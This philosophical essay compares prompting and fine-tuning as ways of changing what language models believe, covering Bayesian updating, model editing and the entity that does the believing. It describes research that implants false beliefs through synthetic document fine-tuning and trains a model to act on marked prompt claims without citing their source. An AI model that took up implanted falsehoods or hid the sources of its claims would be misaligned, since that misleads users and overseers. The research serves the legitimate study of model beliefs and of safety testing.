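If having beliefs requires being able to learn, language models seem to have none, because nothing a user types changes the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn in context, for example by responding to corrections during a conversation. A model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

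They then connect this reply to the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief. They propose that a model's activations hold its occurrent representations, which respond to evidence, and its weights hold its dispositional ones, which do not. By Helton's standard, a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional beliefs, though the contents of its weights would still guide what it does.

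The proposal fits a single question and answer, but it has trouble with a longer conversation. Suppose a prompt gives a firm's new address and the user then asks for help with a lunch menu. While the model writes the menu, attention may give the address almost no weight, but the model would still give the address if asked, and would use it on an invoice or in directions. Harry's opinion of plaid ties works the same way when he is thinking about something else, so the address in the cache has the role of a dispositional belief. A fact from the weights can also become occurrent, because the model has to represent the capital of France in its activations to name it.

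In linear attention, engineers can convert a prompt exactly into a matrix and load it as a parameter. This is another problem for the view that prompting changes occurrent beliefs and fine-tuning changes dispositional ones, because it would be strange if saving the matrix to a file turned an occurrent belief into a dispositional one.

More accurately, the weights hold long-lasting dispositions, the cache holds short-lived ones, and the activations at the current step hold any occurrent states. Helton's argument then leaves room for dispositional beliefs as well. If a user gives the model good evidence that the firm has moved again, the model's answers to all later questions about the address can change, although its weights stay the same.

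### Evidence and starting points

The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests another way to separate the two methods. A prompt supplies evidence, while a fine-tune changes the probabilities the model starts from. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that a firm has moved. Its prompt then includes a letter with a new address at the top, which is nine times as likely if the firm has moved as if it has not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

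$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{9}{1} = 1$$

Odds of one to one are a probability of 50%. Suppose engineers instead retrain the model to start at 50% with no letter. A photograph of removal vans, which is independent of the letter and equally strong evidence, has the following effects:

| Evidence in the prompt | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| The letter | 50% | 90% |
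| The photograph | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 99% |

The original model with the letter in its context gives the same answer, 50%, as the retrained model without it. Adding the photograph to both contexts raises both answers to 90%. Removing the letter and the photograph returns the original model to 10%, while the retrained model goes back to 50%.

If the engineers retrained the model *because of* the letter, putting the letter in the prompt later counts the same evidence twice and raises the probability to 90%. With the original model, a second copy of the letter in the prompt would not have this effect if the model identified it as a copy.

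A person cannot unread a letter, so deleting one from a prompt has no close parallel in human life. More often, someone tells the person that the letter was a mistake. The original model has both the letter and the correction in its context, and an ideal reasoner in its position would go back to 10%. The retrained model has the correction in its context but not the letter. It may lower its estimate, but nothing in the 50% figure shows that it was based on a letter.

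Retraining can also keep the 10% but change how much a letter counts, for example by raising the ratio from 9:1 to 81:1. The model would then respond differently to every such letter it read. So "changing the prior" describes only part of what fine-tuning can do.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* comes closest to testing this picture. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers typical of a particular outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. They also *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations. To find the vector, they took the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of text. They then modelled the log-odds that the model would answer in line with the outlook as

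$$b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With $\alpha$ above zero, each new example adds less than the one before.

If $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts this to four. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

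The researchers interpret the examples as evidence and the steering as a change of prior. The formula's good fit does not establish this, because the formula only adds the two effects and would predict the same behaviour if the labels were swapped. They chose these labels because steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the examples are, but a sentence placed at the top of every prompt could do that too. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about fine-tuning. It does show that two quite different ways of influencing a model can affect its apparent belief on a single scale.

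### Changes a model makes and changes made to it

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask which changes of belief can be rational or irrational. Their answer depends on what beliefs are for. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Beliefs are defective when false, and a state without this standard of correctness is not a belief, even if it represents the world.

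They argue that a model trained only to predict text generally lacks such states, because the function of its internal representations is to help predict the text, much of which is false. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the representations a new function and so turn them into beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text selected for its truth might do the same. On this account, fine-tuning can give beliefs to a model that had none, as well as change the beliefs a model already has.

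Yet Hofweber and colleagues also say that fine-tuning a model to adopt a particular belief is not a rational process for the model. It is an "external modification", which someone carries out on the model from outside. What rationality requires is that the resulting beliefs fit together. Suppose an edit raises a model's *credence*, or degree of belief, that the firm has moved to 0.9, but leaves its credence that the firm has not moved at 0.5. The *Brier score* adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better:

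| Credences (moved, not moved) | Score if the firm has moved | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to avoid the incoherent pair, no matter how it acquired that pair.

Hofweber and colleagues think norms for updating on evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that cannot perceive. This seems too strict for prompts. They accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and putting a letter in a prompt is much like telling the model something. If a chatbot's internal states aim at truth, we can reasonably ask whether it gave the letter the right weight. We can't ask this about a fine-tune in the same way, since the training program applies the change whether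 or not the model has any reason to accept it.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with treating weight changes as belief revision. One is that an edit comes without a source. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and whether it was a joke. An editing algorithm usually receives only the words "The Space Needle is in" and the new answer "London". Another is that even a clear edit can have unclear consequences. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else.

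They also ask why a few gradient steps towards a new answer should produce a rational revision, since training never required the model to revise its beliefs well when its weights changed. This argument does not apply to prompts, because predicting a long document requires a model to adjust to the earlier text. Pre-training therefore teaches a model to use new information in its context, but ordinarily gives it no practice in revising its beliefs when its weights change. There may be exceptions, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models being fine-tuned sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative.

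To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about people and places, in which some facts made others more likely. Someone educated at a school of architecture, for example, was more likely to be an architect. They edited one fact and compared the model's probabilities for related facts with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same data and the same edit. The probabilities consistently differed because the edits did not carry over properly to the related facts. This shows that the editing methods revised beliefs poorly, but not that a weight change could never do it well.

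These comparisons depend on being able to measure a model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking whether a claim is true and comparing the total probability of answers that agree with the total for answers that disagree:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}$$

If a model agrees with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. Researchers also ask models to state their confidence, or repeat a question and count the answers. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks a real degree of confidence. Comparing prompts with fine-tunes raises a more specific problem, because a model that is only playing along with its prompt will agree too, so a high score does not show whether it believes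 the claim.

### The conversation as the believer

The same weights serve many conversations at once, and one user may write that the firm has moved while another writes that it has not. If the model as a whole were the believer, it would believe both. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session as a separate agent. On this view, a session that plays chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry, while another session with the same weights would want to write a good poem.

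The philosopher David Chalmers takes a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises the argument as a process of elimination that leaves the thread of conversation. On this account, the entity can't be the weights, which are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. It can't be a particular piece of hardware, because one machine handles many conversations at once and a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. It also can't be a running copy of one model, because a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end the entity.

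If this is right, prompting and fine-tuning affect believers in different ways. A conversation that starts at 10% confidence and rises to 50% after the letter has changed its mind. If engineers instead retrain the model overnight, later conversations start at 50%, so none of them has changed its mind. On this view, fine-tuning is more like giving the next generation a different upbringing. A conversation that continues across the change of model is an exception, because its beliefs would shift without any new evidence.

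On Chalmers's view, however, some of the prompt can be part of a conversation's starting point rather than evidence. A company's system prompt is there before the conversation starts, so if it contains the letter, the conversation begins at 50%, just as it would with the retrained model.

How much belongs to the model and how much to the conversation is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a way to test it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They first asked whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a hidden role, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, a model answered 16 questions, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to take a bet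 at given odds.

The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with one number, its degree of belief. For the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from some answers put the others in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less consistent, and were often more reluctant to act when the researchers described a decision as a bet rather than as a choice with costs.

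For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder also sampled five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage came before. Answers given after one passage helped predict decisions made after another, but usually not as well as answers given after the same passage did. Separate runs of a model therefore share some beliefs and differ in others.

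This complicates the idea that a context changes beliefs only by supplying evidence. The passages were the model's own reasoning and contained no new facts about the patient or the game, so an ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from them. A context can also change what a model seems to believe by leading it to follow one line of thought instead of another, much as people can talk themselves into a conclusion.

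### Believing, supposing and playing a part

A model may also use a claim in its prompt without believing it. Someone who supposes that a firm has moved can work out that its old telephone number is probably wrong, without believing either claim. An actor whose character thinks the firm has moved can say that it has moved without believing it has. Supposition and role-play can produce the same sentences as belief.

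To tell whether a model is conditioning on a letter or only supposing, we can ask it to step outside any supposition or role and say what is really true, while the letter is still in the context. A model that was only supposing or playing a role should then give a different answer, as an actor would if asked between scenes whether the firm has moved. Removing the letter does not distinguish conditioning from supposing, because the model returns to 10% in either case.

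Hase and colleagues discuss the possibility that a language model only simulates the many writers of its training text, so that beliefs belong only to the writer it is simulating at the time. If so, a prompt that presents a claim in a particular voice can change what one simulated writer believes. It is harder to say whose belief fine-tuning changes, which might explain why edits often fail to carry over from one kind of text to another. However, Hase and colleagues note that training a model to answer truthfully and consistently may give it beliefs of its own.

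The answer probably depends on what the prompt claims. If the prompt says that a small firm has moved, the model has no strong contrary belief to return to, and it may have as much reason to accept the claim as a new employee would. If the prompt says that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a great deal of text in the model's training data contradicts it, and going along with the prompt looks more like supposing the claim is true than believing it.

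### How firmly a model holds a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made the most thorough comparison of claims given to a model in prompts with claims taught by training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims of varying plausibility, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For prompting, they had another model write 20 versions of the prompt, designed to be as convincing as possible, and used the best one. For training, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, a method they call *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

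Prompting and fine-tuning both led the model to apply most of the claims indirectly. For example, a model that accepted the higher baking temperature would write code for a smart oven to match, or allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The methods differed when the researchers challenged the model. When told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to "what you actually believe", prompted models went back to the truth much more often than trained ones. Prompted models also often gave way in a debate with another model, while trained models usually held out and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent.

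This is what the test for supposition and role-play is meant to detect, and it suggests that the prompted models had not fully accepted the claims. But the trained models did not believe the claims consistently either. One that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Training worked least well for claims that contradicted basic world knowledge.

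Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the new claims. The probe mostly classed the claims as true and the real facts as false, whether the claims came from a prompt or from training, except when the claims were the most absurd ones. This conflicts with the behavioural result unless the probe picks up what is true *according to the text*, which a model would need to represent even for a story. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods. These probes found most of them, but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training. Detecting a false claim this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it, since the invented documents may have left other traces.

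Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, which conflicts with Helton's requirement that a belief be able to change when good evidence appears. Someone who accepted a claim from one memo and then learned that the memo was false ought to give up the claim. A prompted model that does so may be responding to evidence as a believer should. If a trained model keeps asserting 450°F despite sound arguments, its claim looks less like a belief by Helton's standard. Firmness alone therefore cannot show which method produces the more genuine belief. We would also need to know whether the model gives up the claim more readily in response to good arguments than to bad ones.

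Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) showed in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that prompting and fine-tuning can be combined. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt, so that researchers could test how models behave under false beliefs without retraining them each time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of claims, with each document beginning with its claim between the markers. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

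The model succeeded only if it acted on the claim in the prompt and did not mention the prompt as its source. For instance, when the prompt said that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, the model was supposed to consider the altitude when planning a trip to the capital. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

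For most kinds of claim, the model drew indirect conclusions nearly as often as a model trained on that one claim, but it abandoned the claims more easily when users pushed back. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less in a readout of its activations than in the original model's readout for the same claims, so the trained model did not seem to be flagging the claims as false while answering as if they were true.

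Not mentioning the prompt is a questionable sign of belief. An employee who says "according to the memo, we've moved" usually believes the memo. In one test, the original model acted on about 30% of the claims, but it both acted on the claim and left out its source in only 8% of cases. Some of the difference may be due to honest citation rather than disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger later used reinforcement learning to discourage such mentions, and they warn that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning its source without changing what it believed.

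Still, the experiment separates where a claim is stored from how the model treats it, which usually go together. The claims were in the context and, like any prompt, had no effect once they were removed. Yet the model often treated them as its own knowledge, as it would after fine-tuning. How firmly a model holds a claim from its prompt depends partly on how it was trained to treat prompts.

### One kind of change, or two

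One argument that there is only one kind of belief change starts with how people learn. Suppose someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm has moved reads a letter and concludes that it probably has. A year later, they remember the conclusion but not the letter. If the letter turns out to be a mistake, they won't know to return to 10%, because they have forgotten that their belief depended on it. Yet we don't say that forgetting the letter turned the belief into a different kind of belief. Bayesians likewise use the probability reached after one piece of evidence as the starting point for the next.

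A retrained model that starts at 50% is like the person who has forgotten the letter. The remaining differences are then practical, such as how long a belief lasts and whether a record of its source survives, and engineers can change both. They can save a prompt and reuse it for years, or train a model to cite the documents it learned from. This argument supports the view that parameters and context differ only in degree.

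The argument for two kinds of belief change starts from how the change happens. The person who forgot the letter had first read it and judged it to be good evidence. Similarly, a model reading a prompt can weigh the letter against its existing beliefs and reject the claim that New York City is in the Himalayas. Fine-tuning does not require the model to make any such judgment. The same training procedure works for a true address, a false one, or a new habit of trusting every letter. A person whose opinion was changed like this, by a drug or an operation, would have a new belief without having learned anything. This argument favours the fixed-rule view because it separates a change that the rule produces from a change to the rule.

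The argument that prompting and fine-tuning are two kinds of belief change is stronger for edits and narrow fine-tunes than for training in general. Pre-training also changes the weights from outside, and it supplies nearly everything a model could use to judge a letter. If weight changes could never count as learning from evidence, a model would have no well-founded knowledge to judge its prompts with. People also learn through physical changes in the brain that they do not choose or examine, which suggests that weight changes can count as learning from evidence too.

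There seem to be two kinds of change. In one, a system uses abilities it already has to respond to new information. In the other, something alters the system without using those abilities. Prompting is normally the first kind and editing a single fact is normally the second, but the distinction doesn't depend on whether the change is stored in weights or context. For example, Tandon and colleagues' model trains some of its own MLPs on each batch of text it reads. Its pre-training prepared it for these updates, so changing its weights is part of how it reads. If such a model read the firm's letter and raised its estimate to 50%, it would have changed its weights and responded to evidence in the same step.
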